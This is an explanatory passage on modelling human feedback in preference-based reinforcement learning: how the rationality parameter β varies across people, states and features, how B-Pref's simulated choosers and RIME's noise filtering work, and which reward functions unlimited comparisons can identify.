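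When β is low, a demonstrator often produces one of the many trajectories that reveal little about the reward. A program that asks for comparisons can leave those out and offer two trajectories on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree. But the program may choose a poor pair to compare, so comparisons lose their advantage over demonstrations once the person is reliable enough to choose well from the full set of trajectories.

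An incorrect β can therefore lead the program to ask the wrong questions as well as misinterpret the answers. In one simulation, the program assumed β was 1 for every type of feedback, when the true values were 10 for comparisons, 1 for emergency stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. Correcting β when choosing questions mattered a lot in that case. In another simulation, the program assumed 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1 and demonstrations were the most reliable. It mostly asked for demonstrations with or without the correction, and correcting β when interpreting the answers mattered more.

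### The user study

Seven people then gave feedback on the coloured grid. Each person received five reward functions and provided five demonstrations and five comparisons per function. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The grid moved at six steps a second, and the agent kept sliding if the person didn't press a key in time. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each route were on each colour. The researchers fitted β to four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

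| Feedback | Fitted β compared with β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no clear difference | 0.34 |
| Program chooses between the two | better | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so there was little noise for β to describe. They could work out the better route by multiplying the counts by the rewards on the screen. Calibration might help more when people compare two backflips by eye, since they can't calculate which is better. The 35 trials also came from only seven people, so they provide fewer than 35 independent observations.

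Calibration is also hard outside the laboratory. It's easy to tell someone that red tiles are worth 5 points, but much harder to give them a numerical reward function for polite replies and have them judge by it. Even people who could judge this way might follow somebody else's reward function less reliably than their own tastes. Ghosal and colleagues describe estimating β without calibration as an open question.

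### A separate β for each person

The simplest way to let β vary is to give each person s their own value:

P(A over B) = logistic(β_s[S(A) − S(B)])

Shejole and colleagues estimate these values together with the rewards, without using any questions whose answers are already known. They study comparisons made by paid online workers, some of whom click at random to finish sooner. A worker who clicks at random has β = 0, and one who tends to choose the worse option has a negative β.

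Their algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating the βs. With the rewards held fixed, it updates a worker's β using the score differences d between the options they chose and those they rejected:

new β = Σd / (2Σκd²), where κ = tanh(βd/2) / (2βd)

Here κ takes its limiting value of 1/4 when βd is 0. Suppose the two options in every pair differ by 1 point and a worker picks the better one in eight of ten pairs. The sum of d is 8 − 2 = 6. Starting from β = 0, the updates give 1.2, 1.34, 1.37 and so on, approaching the usual maximum likelihood estimate of 1.39. After each full round, the program rescales the rewards to a standard size and adjusts the βs to compensate, because the choices determine only the ratios between the βs.

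Allowing β to be negative creates a further ambiguity. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from the choices whether workers are answering honestly under one reward function or deliberately choosing the worse trajectory under the opposite one. Resolving this requires assuming that most workers are honest. Shejole and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on real and synthetic data, particularly when many of the workers were spammers.

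A person's β can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) mentions that an increasing β could describe someone who explores at first and settles down later.

### Specialists

One number per person isn't enough if people know more about some things than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, make β depend on both the person and the pair:

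β(A, B) = a × exp(−‖b([g(A), g(B)] − c)‖²)

This is a bell-shaped function, although the printed formula leaves out the minus sign. Here g summarises a clip in a few numbers, c is the centre of the person's expertise, b sets how quickly expertise falls off with distance from c, and a is the peak level of expertise.

One test used four simulated teachers who specialised in different areas to train agents to balance a pole on a cart and to walk on two legs. When the program picked a teacher at random for each question, the agents' final rewards averaged 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. When it always asked the teacher with the highest β for that pair of trajectories, the averages were 756 on the pole task and 890 on the walking task. The pole results varied a lot across the five runs, with standard deviations above 330.

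Some pairs fall outside every teacher's expertise, for example when the two clips belong to different specialisms. Choosing pairs of similar clips makes this less likely, but it can also produce uninformative questions. This method raised the walking score to 950 and lowered the pole score to 580. Choosing pairs of similar clips on which an ensemble of reward networks disagreed gave a walking score of 939 and a pole score of 794.

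The program in these tests had access to every teacher's β, which nobody would know for real people. The results therefore show how much an agent could gain from asking the right expert, but not how to find that expert.

### Difficulty that depends on the state

People may also be less reliable in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, moves β inside the sum over the steps of a trajectory. His formula is for demonstrations and uses costs, but with rewards and two options it becomes

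log-odds of A over B = Σ_A β(s)r(s) − Σ_B β(s)r(s)

where s is the state at each step. This changes what β does. Suppose A earns a reward of 3 in an unfamiliar state where β is 0.1, and B earns 1 in a familiar state where β is 1. The log-odds are 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so people choose A only 33% of the time although its reward is higher. A single positive β for the whole pair could never produce this result. Inside the sum, β works as a weight on the reward.

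The scale ambiguity now applies to each state separately. A reward of 2 with β = 0.5 is indistinguishable from a reward of 1 with β = 1. Lerner's remedy is to observe several people who share a reward function but have different βs, and to require the reward and β to be weighted sums of the same features. Without the second condition, we could still double the reward in one state and halve everybody's β there. The condition rules out most such changes.

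Lerner intended to test the model on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game, but writes that he failed to run the experiments. His only result is from a grid world, where the program recovered the parameters of simulated agents that followed his own formula. So far there is no evidence that the model describes people better than a constant β does.

### Distance between the options

In the moderate utility model, which the economists Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon have analysed, the difficulty of a comparison depends on how far apart the two options are:

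P(A over B) = F([S(A) − S(B)] / d(A, B))

F is an increasing curve such as the logistic, and d is the distance between the two clips, so 1/d acts as β. If one clip is better by 1 point, the logistic curve gives it an 88% chance of being chosen when d is 0.5 and a 62% chance when d is 2. In this model, similar clips are therefore easier to compare.

Thurstone's formula is the special case in which the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. The model can therefore fit the earlier example with the confusing clip, which no model with one fixed curve and a constant β can fit.

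The distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance through B, so d(A, C) is at most d(A, B) + d(B, C). The score difference between A and C is exactly the sum of the other two differences, so its ratio to the distance is at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios. So if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the probability that A beats C must be at least the smaller of those two probabilities. This condition is weaker than strong stochastic transitivity, and researchers can test it by asking people to compare each of the three pairs many times. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, but A beats C only 70% of the time, the model is wrong. Researchers can't run this test on most RLHF datasets because each pair appears only once.

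### Features that people overlook

In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, each feature l has its own β, which can change from one question to the next:

log-odds of A over B = Σ β_l w_l [Φ_l(A) − Φ_l(B)]

Here w_l is the weight the person gives to the feature. A β_l of 0 means they ignored it when answering. Choices reveal only the product of β_l and w_l, so they don't show whether the person overlooked a feature or doesn't care about it.

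Merker and colleagues set β instead of estimating it. Their robot first uses the person's demonstrations to identify features the person handled poorly, such as the distance between a coffee mug and a bystander. It then tells the person to focus on one of these features, sets that feature's β to a positive constant and sets β to 0 for all the others. When the robot doesn't tell the person what to focus on, it uses the same β for every feature.

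In simulations, the robot's reward estimates improved by up to 30.8% over a standard method after a few questions. A better prior, rather than the βs, produced that gain by removing misleading information from the demonstrations. The explanations helped at first, but when the robot was unsure about only one feature, the results later got worse. The simulated people considered only that feature, so their answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

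Twelve people then answered questions with and without the improved prior and the explanations. After ten questions per task, the prior and the explanations had each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). People also found the questions easier with the explanations. This is good evidence that directing people's attention helps, but the study didn't measure whether they ignored the other features completely. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features.

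### Answers that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each recorded answer:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β drops to one half, and k sets how sharply it drops. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

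Researchers trained language models on questions designed to trigger biases. One question describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For the larger of two datasets, with about 29,000 questions, the researchers created the preference labels themselves and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four.

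A model trained with β = 1 gave the unbiased answer to 1.8% of the test questions, compared with 42.4% before any training and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. Other constant values (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) did no better than 1, as we would expect from the scale ambiguity. The improvement depended on how well the language model used as a judge recognised the bias. For types of bias it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with β = 1. For types where its judgments were close to guessing, accuracy was at most 1 point higher.

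This β depends on which answer the person gave, so it is no longer part of a choice model in the usual sense. Suppose the unbiased answer scores 2 points more. If the person picks it, β is 0.98 and the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.88. If they pick the biased answer, β is 0.02 and the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.49. These probabilities add up to 1.37, whereas those in a usual choice model add up to 1. In practice, β acts as a weight that makes suspicious answers count for less. The labels did not come from real annotators, and the researchers chose k and θ using examples with known correct answers, so the results may not carry over to questions of taste.

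### Careless people and missing features

A fitted β can be low because the person chooses inconsistently, but also because the program's reward function lacks something they care about. Suppose someone cares about a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and the reward function includes only speed. Each feature has a weight of 2, and the person's β is 1. In each pair, one car is better by 1 on speed. That same car is better by 1 on distance in half the pairs, and the other car is better by 1 on distance in the rest.

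When one car is better on both features, the score difference is 4 and the person chooses that car 98% of the time. When the advantages conflict, the scores are equal and the person chooses each car half the time. Overall, they pick the faster car 74% of the time. If the program uses speed's true weight of 2, it estimates β at 0.53, about half the true value of 1. The estimate is too low because the program treats the effect of distance as noise.

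Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this with people who physically pushed a robot arm to correct it. If someone pushes the arm away from their body, and the robot only has a feature for height above the table, it may notice that the push also lowered the arm slightly and conclude that the person wants it lower. To detect this, the researchers compare the person's push, u, with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, u*:

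β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and ‖u‖² measures its effort. With k = 7, efforts of 10 and 9 give a β of 3.5, and efforts of 10 and 3 give 0.5. A push straight down lowers the arm efficiently, so it gets a high β. A sideways push that happens to lower the arm gets a low β because it wastes most of its effort.

Twelve people each pushed a robot arm to correct a particular feature, such as the arm's height or the angle of the cup it was holding. The researchers calculated β twice, once with that feature in the robot's model and once without it. The estimates were significantly higher with the feature included (p = 0.0017). Both calculations used the same recorded pushes, so differences in how careful people were can't explain the result.

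In a second study, also with 12 people, the robot learned less from corrections with a low β. When the robot didn't know the feature, its behaviour was closer to what people had asked for than with a method that treated every correction as reliable (p = 0.001). When it knew the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Ignoring a correction limits the damage, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

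The estimator doesn't transfer to comparisons, because pressing a key takes the same effort whatever the reason for the choice. Asking the same question again can help instead. In the car example, a program that models only speed predicts that the person will repeat their answer 62% of the time, but they would actually repeat it 73% of the time. Someone who is merely careless wouldn't be more consistent than the program predicts, unless they remember their first answer.

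High consistency with a low β therefore points to a fault in the model, though not necessarily a missing feature. The model would also fail to explain consistent answers from someone who judges trajectories by regret when the program assumes partial return, or from someone who always makes the same mistake. To find the cause, researchers could look for what the unexplained answers have in common or ask people for their reasons.

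## How are slips, ties and forgetting modelled in simulated choosers?

A low β describes someone who often gets close pairs wrong, but it describes carelessness poorly, because a person can press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. People also decline to answer, call two clips equal and forget how a clip began. B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, includes a simulated chooser that can do all of these things, including pressing the wrong key.

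### Four steps to an answer

The chooser knows the true reward of every step in segments A and B. It answers as follows:

1. If the larger of the two partial returns is below a threshold, δ_skip, the chooser skips the question and the program discards the pair.
2. If the partial returns differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, the chooser reports a tie and the label is (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise, the chooser picks A with probability logistic(β[S(A) − S(B)]), where S = Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ and H is the number of steps.
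4. With probability ε, it then records the opposite answer.

The discount factor γ in step 3 gives a trajectory's last step full weight and each earlier step less, the reverse of usual discounting. This models someone who mostly remembers how the clip ended. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the last ten steps have 65% of the total weight, and the first step has 0.6% of the last step's weight.

In the thermostat example, A's rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and B's are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the four weights are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the scores are 2.71 and 1.9 instead of 3 and 2. At β = 1 the chooser picks A 69% of the time, compared with 73% without forgetting. A slip rate of 0.1 lowers the 69% to 65%. The skip and tie rules use the unweighted sums of rewards, so forgetting does not affect whether the chooser answers.

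### The six choosers

Lee and colleagues change one setting at a time to isolate the effect of each kind of error. Oracle is the errorless chooser, with β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at 0.

| Chooser | Change from Oracle | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always picks the higher partial return |
| Stoc | β = 1 | makes more errors when the scores are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
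| Skip | δ_skip > 0 | ignores pairs in which neither clip is any good |
| Equal | δ_equal > 0 | reports ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | gives little weight to early steps |

The appendix of the paper lists ε = 0 for Mistake, presumably a misprint, since that would make it the same as Oracle.

Both thresholds are 10% of the average return that the current agent earns over a stretch as long as the clip. For example, if the agent averages 30 points per clip, each threshold is 3. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because rewards have different scales in different tasks. Stoc uses a β of 1 in every task, so it makes more errors in tasks with small rewards.

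Myopic's errors are systematic. Suppose clip A earns 1 point per step for the first 25 of its 50 steps and nothing afterwards, while clip B earns 1 point per step only in the last 10. The partial returns are 25 and 10, but Myopic's scores are 0.7 and 6.5, so it picks B every time, and repeating the query would not reveal the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues left discounting out of their choice model, in effect assuming that people don't care at what point in a clip something happens. They note that discounting would also be reasonable, as would inferring a person's discounting from their answers.

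### Which errors did the most harm

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on four simulated tasks. In two tasks, a robot learns to walk on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped), and in the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore without any answers, so that the first clips it shows are varied. PEBBLE did better in most tasks.

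Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two choosers whose answers can be wrong at random. On Quadruped, Skip and Equal led to better results than Oracle.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports PEBBLE's returns with some of the same choosers. On Quadruped, the average return was 620 with Oracle, 743 with Equal, 776 with Skip and 623 with Myopic. Each average covers only five runs, and the standard deviation with Oracle was 194, so the higher returns with Equal and Skip could be due to chance. The harm from wrong answers is much clearer, since the return was only 125 when the chooser flipped 30% of its answers.

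Ties could plausibly help. Oracle has to pick a winner even if the clips differ by a hundredth of a point, and the loss function treats that answer like any other, so it pushes the two scores apart. A tie indicates that they are close. In one test with the Equal chooser, Lee and colleagues selected pairs on which the reward networks disagreed. This produced more ties than random selection, but the agent earned higher returns. Christiano and colleagues also found ties informative as long as they weren't too common. In their Atari games, both clips often scored nothing, and the simulated chooser then reported a tie.

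### Random answers and flipped answers

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people's error rate doesn't fall to zero even when one clip is far better than the other. Half of these random answers match the intended answer by luck, so this amounts to a 5% slip rate. B-Pref's Mistake chooser flips 10% of its answers, twice that rate.

With a slip rate of ε, the probability of recording A becomes

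P′(A over B) = (1 − 2ε) × P(A over B) + ε

The table uses β = 1. The last three columns show how far one wrong answer, B, lowers the estimated score difference when the step size is 1.

| Score difference | P(A), no slips | P(A), ε = 0.05 | P(A), ε = 0.1 | Effect of B, no slips | Effect of B, ε = 0.05 | Effect of B, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.685 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
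| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.862 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 0.895 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The slip rate caps the probability of A at 0.95 or 0.90, however large the score difference. (Mistake itself applies the flips to otherwise errorless answers, so it is right 90% of the time even when the scores are close.) The cap also limits the influence of a single wrong answer. Without slips, the only explanation for a surprising answer is that the scores are wrong, so the program changes them a lot. Allowing for slips adds the explanation that the person pressed the wrong key, which becomes the more likely one as the score difference grows.

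In the earlier comparison between a true reward and a rival that rates both trajectories equally, one mistake at β = 5 favoured the rival by 11,000 to 1 and took 14 correct answers to offset. A slip rate of 5% reduces these figures to 10 to 1 and 4 answers, and a rate of 10% reduces them to 5 to 1 and 3 answers.

A program that assumes too many slips ignores answers that should have changed its estimate. Suppose a person picks A nine times out of ten. If the program assumes no slips, the estimated log-odds are 2.2. With ε = 0.05 they are 2.8, and with ε = 0.1 they are infinite, because slips alone can account for the one choice of B. Researchers therefore can't tell from a single pair whether the person is careless or finds the comparison hard. They also need pairs whose two trajectories have very different scores, where a Boltzmann chooser makes hardly any errors but a careless one still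 does.

Label smoothing resembles a slip rate in the choice model, but it changes the label from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05) instead of changing the predicted probability. This keeps the estimated log-odds from growing without limit, but at a score difference of 5, a wrong answer still lowers the estimate by 0.94 times the step size. Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains from smoothing with the Mistake chooser. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with 30% flipped answers, PEBBLE's return on Walker was 425 with smoothing and 431 without. These results aren't evidence against a slip rate, since smoothing doesn't reduce the effect of surprising answers in the same way.

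### When two clips look about equal

B-Pref's Equal chooser reports a tie whenever the difference is below its threshold and never otherwise. Real people would be less exact. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, allow for this with a just-noticeable difference, δ, the smallest difference that a person can perceive. If d = β[S(A) − S(B)], then

P(A) = logistic(d − δ)

P(B) = logistic(−d − δ)

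P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

We can think of the person as perceiving d plus logistic noise, and answering "about equal" when the total lies between −δ and δ. With δ = 1 and equal scores (d = 0), they report a tie 46% of the time and pick each clip 27% of the time. If d is 3, still with δ = 1, they report a tie 10% of the time, pick A 88% of the time and pick B 2% of the time. When δ is 0, nobody reports a tie and the formula becomes the usual logistic one.

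A tie also changes the estimate more in this model than it does with the label (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the program estimates d at 3 and the person says the clips are about equal. With a step size of 1, the estimate falls by 0.45 under the (0.5, 0.5) label and by 0.86 under the three-answer model with δ = 1. For small δ, the second change is almost exactly twice the first. The (0.5, 0.5) label is therefore a reasonable shortcut, but it gives ties too little weight if the person has a just-noticeable difference.

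### Filtering out wrong answers

Since flipped answers did the most harm in B-Pref, later researchers tried to detect and remove them. Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, builds on PEBBLE. It relies on the finding that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so an answer to which the network assigns a very low probability is likely to be wrong.

For each recorded answer, RIME calculates −log p, where p is the probability that the current reward network gives to that answer. It trains on answers for which −log p is below a threshold that becomes stricter during training. If p is below 1 in 1,000 (−log p above 6.9), RIME reverses the answer and trains on the result. It leaves out the answers in between. Because a bad network would filter out good answers, RIME first trains the network to predict the bonus that the robot earns for exploring unfamiliar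 states.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks with five slip rates and ten runs of each. Averaged over the slip rates, RIME's return was 838 on Walker and 416 on Quadruped, compared with 692 and 209 for PEBBLE. The robot arm pressed the button in 86% of attempts with RIME and 50% with PEBBLE. The two methods did equally well on a running task with the Half-Cheetah.

Results still got worse as the slip rate rose. With 500 answers on Walker, RIME's return fell from 909 at a slip rate of 10% to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. With 1,000 answers, the return at 30% rose to 741.

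### Errors that depend on the clips

RIME's main tests used flips that were equally likely for every pair. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constant ε with a slip rate that depends on what the two clips contain. They start from an errorless chooser and flip 10, 20, 30 or 40% of its answers, using several rules to decide which ones:

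| Type of error | Pairs that the chooser tends to get wrong |
|---|---|
| Similarity | clips with similar states and actions, or similar summaries by a neural network |
| Magnitude | clips that differ greatly in the size of the robot's movements or the forces behind them |
| Margin | clips to which the reward network currently gives almost the same score |
| Hybrid | a mixture of margin errors with one of the other two types |

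They also include an adversarial type, which uses the true answers to find errors that RIME's filter is likely to miss. There are eight types, counting variants, and each result averages five runs.

RIME's average return on Walker, Half-Cheetah and Quadruped was lower with these errors than with the same number of uniform ones in 65 of 96 comparisons. It was lower in 20 of 24 comparisons at an error rate of 10%, but in only 11 of 24 at 20%. On three robot-arm tasks, it was lower in all 15 comparisons at 10%. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the average return on Quadruped with 10% uniform errors was 575, with a standard deviation of 270.

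Margin errors and some of the hybrids had the largest effects. With 40% errors on Half-Cheetah, RIME's return was 309 for uniform errors and 2 for margin errors. PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored 188 with margin errors. RIME's filter can't identify these errors because when the network gives both clips the same score, p is 0.5 and −log p is 0.69 whether the answer is right or wrong.

Errors on similar clips were sometimes less harmful than errors spread uniformly over all pairs. When 40% of the answers on Walker were wrong, RIME's return was 360 if the chooser confused clips with similar states and actions, and 120 if the errors were uniform. Li and colleagues point out that similar clips usually have similar rewards, so a wrong answer about them does little damage.

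They also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods that don't filter answers. They report that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Half-Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final returns in their tables support a weaker claim. Leaving out uniform and adversarial errors, RIME did worse than at least one of the other methods in 86%, 46% and 29% of cases respectively. So a filter built for uniform errors can fail badly when errors depend on the clips, but it still often helps.

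Margin errors probably don't resemble human ones. A person can't see the reward network's scores, so their mistakes would follow the network's uncertainty only if the same pairs were hard for both. The margin rule also flips every answer below its threshold, so the simulated chooser is always wrong about those pairs, whereas a person who couldn't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time.

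Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which can interpret images, as choosers. Their errors arise from the models themselves instead of following a set rule. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered wrongly 46% of the time. An agent trained on its answers had a return of −201, while one trained with the same rate of uniform errors did far worse, at −2,237. Most of the mistakes involved images that looked alike. The two larger models were wrong 7% and 0.8% of the time, and uniform errors at those rates led to slightly better results than the models' own errors, though each result came from a single run. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal, no model's answers were good enough to train a successful agent.

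Knowing how a chooser goes wrong helps a lot. Li and colleagues gave the program information that nobody would have about a real person: that the errors concerned similar clips, and how many there were. The program could then leave out the most similar pairs, and it consistently did better than RIME on Walker.

### Testing a model on its own choices

Researchers who use simulated choosers decide what the errors look like, and that choice can determine which method performs best. A method that assumes a 10% slip rate should do well with the Mistake chooser, and one that assumes β = 1 and no slips should do well with Stoc. Neither result would show which chooser is more like a person.

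A bad result in such a test is more informative. Lee and colleagues' algorithms often did badly with Stoc even though they use the same formula, so a wrong choice model can't be the explanation. Random errors do harm even when the algorithm has the right formula for them, because they reduce the information in each answer.

B-Pref avoids part of the circularity because its algorithms don't account for slips or forgetting. But all six of its simulated choosers base their choices on partial return. None judges clips by regret or has preferences that change over time. A method can therefore perform well with all six and still misinterpret the choices of a person who compares clips on some other basis.

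Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that B-Pref's simulated errors may differ from people's and call for more realistic errors. When they asked five students without robotics training to compare attempts at a backflip, the answers disagreed with an expert's reward function almost 40% of the time. RIME learned the backflip from 100 of these answers and did better than PEBBLE. But not all of the disagreements were necessarily slips, because the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip than the expert did.

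Researchers still use B-Pref's errors in place of human ones. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulate users who rate single clips as good or bad, and apply one of five B-Pref error types, chosen at random, to each rating. This changes 16% of the ratings at one noise level and 28% at the other. Their method, which groups users with similar tastes, kept most of its advantage at both levels, but they leave tests with real people's preferences to future work.

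## What can unlimited choices reveal about the reward?

Suppose that the choice model is correct and that people compare every pair of trajectories as often as we like. We then know each choice probability exactly, and we can run the logistic formula backwards to get the score difference:

S(A) − S(B) = (1/β) log[P(A over B) / P(B over A)]

But different reward functions can produce the same score differences, so the reward function may still be unknown. The examples below assume that we know β, since otherwise the scale of the rewards would be unknown too.

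In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which reward functions fit each of several kinds of data, using discounted partial return as the score. They don't treat ambiguity as a problem when every reward function that fits the choices leads to the same best behaviour, because an agent can then use any of them.

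### Comparing whole trajectories

In the earlier walking task, the reward is −1 per step. Two agents start six steps from the goal, and one arrives in six steps and the other in eight, so their returns are −6 and −8. A second reward function gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. The returns become 0 and −2, so the difference is still 2 and the choice probability is the same.

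The second reward function comes from the first by potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state after the step, and the potential Φ is any function of the state that equals 0 where the task ends. In the example, Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1. Each step adds the potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for the starting potential, so the new score is S(A) − Φ(start).

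Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is any change to the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach. The other is potential shaping with the same potential at every possible starting state. If some agents started six steps away and others four, the shaping above would add 6 to the first group's returns and 4 to the second's, and comparisons between the groups would reveal the shaping.

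Neither change affects the best behaviour, because potential shaping doesn't alter the optimal policies and an agent can't take unreachable steps. Unlimited choices between whole trajectories therefore provide enough information to find an optimal policy.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a constant shift as the only ambiguity in standard preference-based learning. This matches the result for whole trajectories if the shift applies to their returns, which the choices determine up to an added constant. But many reward functions, related by potential shaping, give the same returns.

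### Comparing segments of any length

Potential shaping no longer cancels when a segment stops before the goal. It changes the score of an n-step segment from S to S + γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start). If one agent walks from six steps away from the goal to four, and another from six to eight, both have a partial return of −2 under the original reward. Under the second reward function, their scores are 0 and −4. The probability of choosing the first segment rises from 0.5 to 0.98, so choices between segments can distinguish reward functions that choices between whole trajectories can't.

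According to Skalse and colleagues, Boltzmann comparisons of segments of every length determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, which contains a state but no step and has a score of 0:

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log[P(step over nothing) / P(nothing over step)]

If people prefer the step to nothing 27% of the time and β is 1, its reward is −1.

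It's hard to imagine asking a person this question, because they would have to compare a clip with no clip. The theorem doesn't require empty segments, but it does require more varied comparisons than most datasets contain. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave the effects of a minimum or maximum segment length to later work.

### From −1 to +1 per step

Most studies show people segments of equal length. If we add a constant c to the reward of every step, each n-step segment gains c × n points (without discounting). The gain cancels in S(A) − S(B), so no choice probability changes.

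In the walking task, adding 2 changes the reward per step from −1 to +1. Two segments that each scored −2 now each score 2, and people still choose each one half the time. But an agent that gains a point for every step will avoid the goal for as long as it can, because reaching it stops the rewards. Even unlimited comparisons of equal-length segments can't show which of the two rewards would produce the agent the person wants.

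Knox and colleagues define identifiability to rule out this kind of failure. They imagine that the choice model generates unlimited choices between all pairs of n-step segments. The model is identifiable if, for every task and every n, each pair of reward function and discount factor that best fits those choices has the same set of optimal policies as the true pair. The partial return model is not identifiable by this definition.

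Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the order of the returns when all episodes have the same length. If each lasts 100 steps, adding 2 per step adds 200 to every return. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant is a case of potential shaping, since a potential of k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to each step. This doesn't hold in a task that ends, because the potential has to be 0 in the terminal state.

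One remedy is to fix the reward at 0 after the task ends and to include segments that end early. Suppose that agent A reaches the goal after one step of a three-step segment and agent B never reaches it. With a reward of −1 per step, the scores are −1 and −3, so people choose A 88% of the time at β = 1. With a reward of +1 per step, the scores are 1 and 3, and they choose A 12% of the time.

Knox and colleagues fitted the partial return and regret models to human preferences from their delivery game. They scored the resulting agents on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is what an agent earns by acting at random. Without segments that ended early, the agent trained with partial return scored −12.7 and the one trained with regret scored 0.999. With those segments included, a tenth of the data was enough for nearly optimal behaviour under either model.

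The remedy assumes that people place no value on the time after an episode ends. They may value it if, for example, a robot that finishes early can start another useful job. Other researchers fix the constant less visibly, by normalising the rewards, penalising large weights or making all episodes equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did. Knox and colleagues point out that these choices also favour some behaviours over others, and ask researchers to explain the resulting bias.

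### An unknown discount factor

Suppose an agent can take 2 points now and finish, or take a step worth nothing followed by one worth 3. If γ is 0.9, waiting is worth 2.7, so the agent should wait. If γ is 0.5, waiting is worth 1.5, so the agent should take the 2 points.

A one-step segment contains only an immediate reward, so the discount factor γ doesn't appear in its partial return. People who compare single steps would make the same choices whatever the value of γ, and their answers can't show which action is best. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that γ is known.

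The discount factor doesn't matter when a chatbot's single reply ends the task, but it could matter if developers used the same learned reward to train a model over several turns of conversation.

Even for a single step, regret depends on future rewards. In the example, taking the 2 points has a regret of 0.7 when γ is 0.9, while waiting has a regret of 0.5 when γ is 0.5. At β = 1, people would therefore prefer the waiting step 67% of the time when γ is 0.9 and 38% of the time when γ is 0.5.

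### A safe action and a risky one

Errorless choices show which trajectory has the higher score, but not by how much. Knox and colleagues show why this matters with a one-decision task. The safe action gives 0 points. The risky action either wins 11 points or loses 10, with equal probability. The table compares this task with a version in which a win gives 9 points.

| | Winning pays 11 | Winning pays 9 |
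|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | risky | safe |
| Errorless ranking by partial return | win, safe, lose | win, safe, lose |
| Safe chosen over win, β = 1 | 17 in a million | 123 in a million |

Two reward functions can rank every pair of trajectories the same way but disagree about whether a risky action is best. An errorless chooser would give the same answers under both, so even infinitely many answers can't show whether the agent should take the risk.

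The same thing can happen without any randomness in the task. Suppose an agent can finish a job either in one step that loses 10 points or in two steps that lose 4 points each. The two-step route is better, but it would be worse if each of its steps lost 6 points. In both cases, an errorless chooser who compares single steps prefers each step of the two-step route to the 10-point step. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed segment length.

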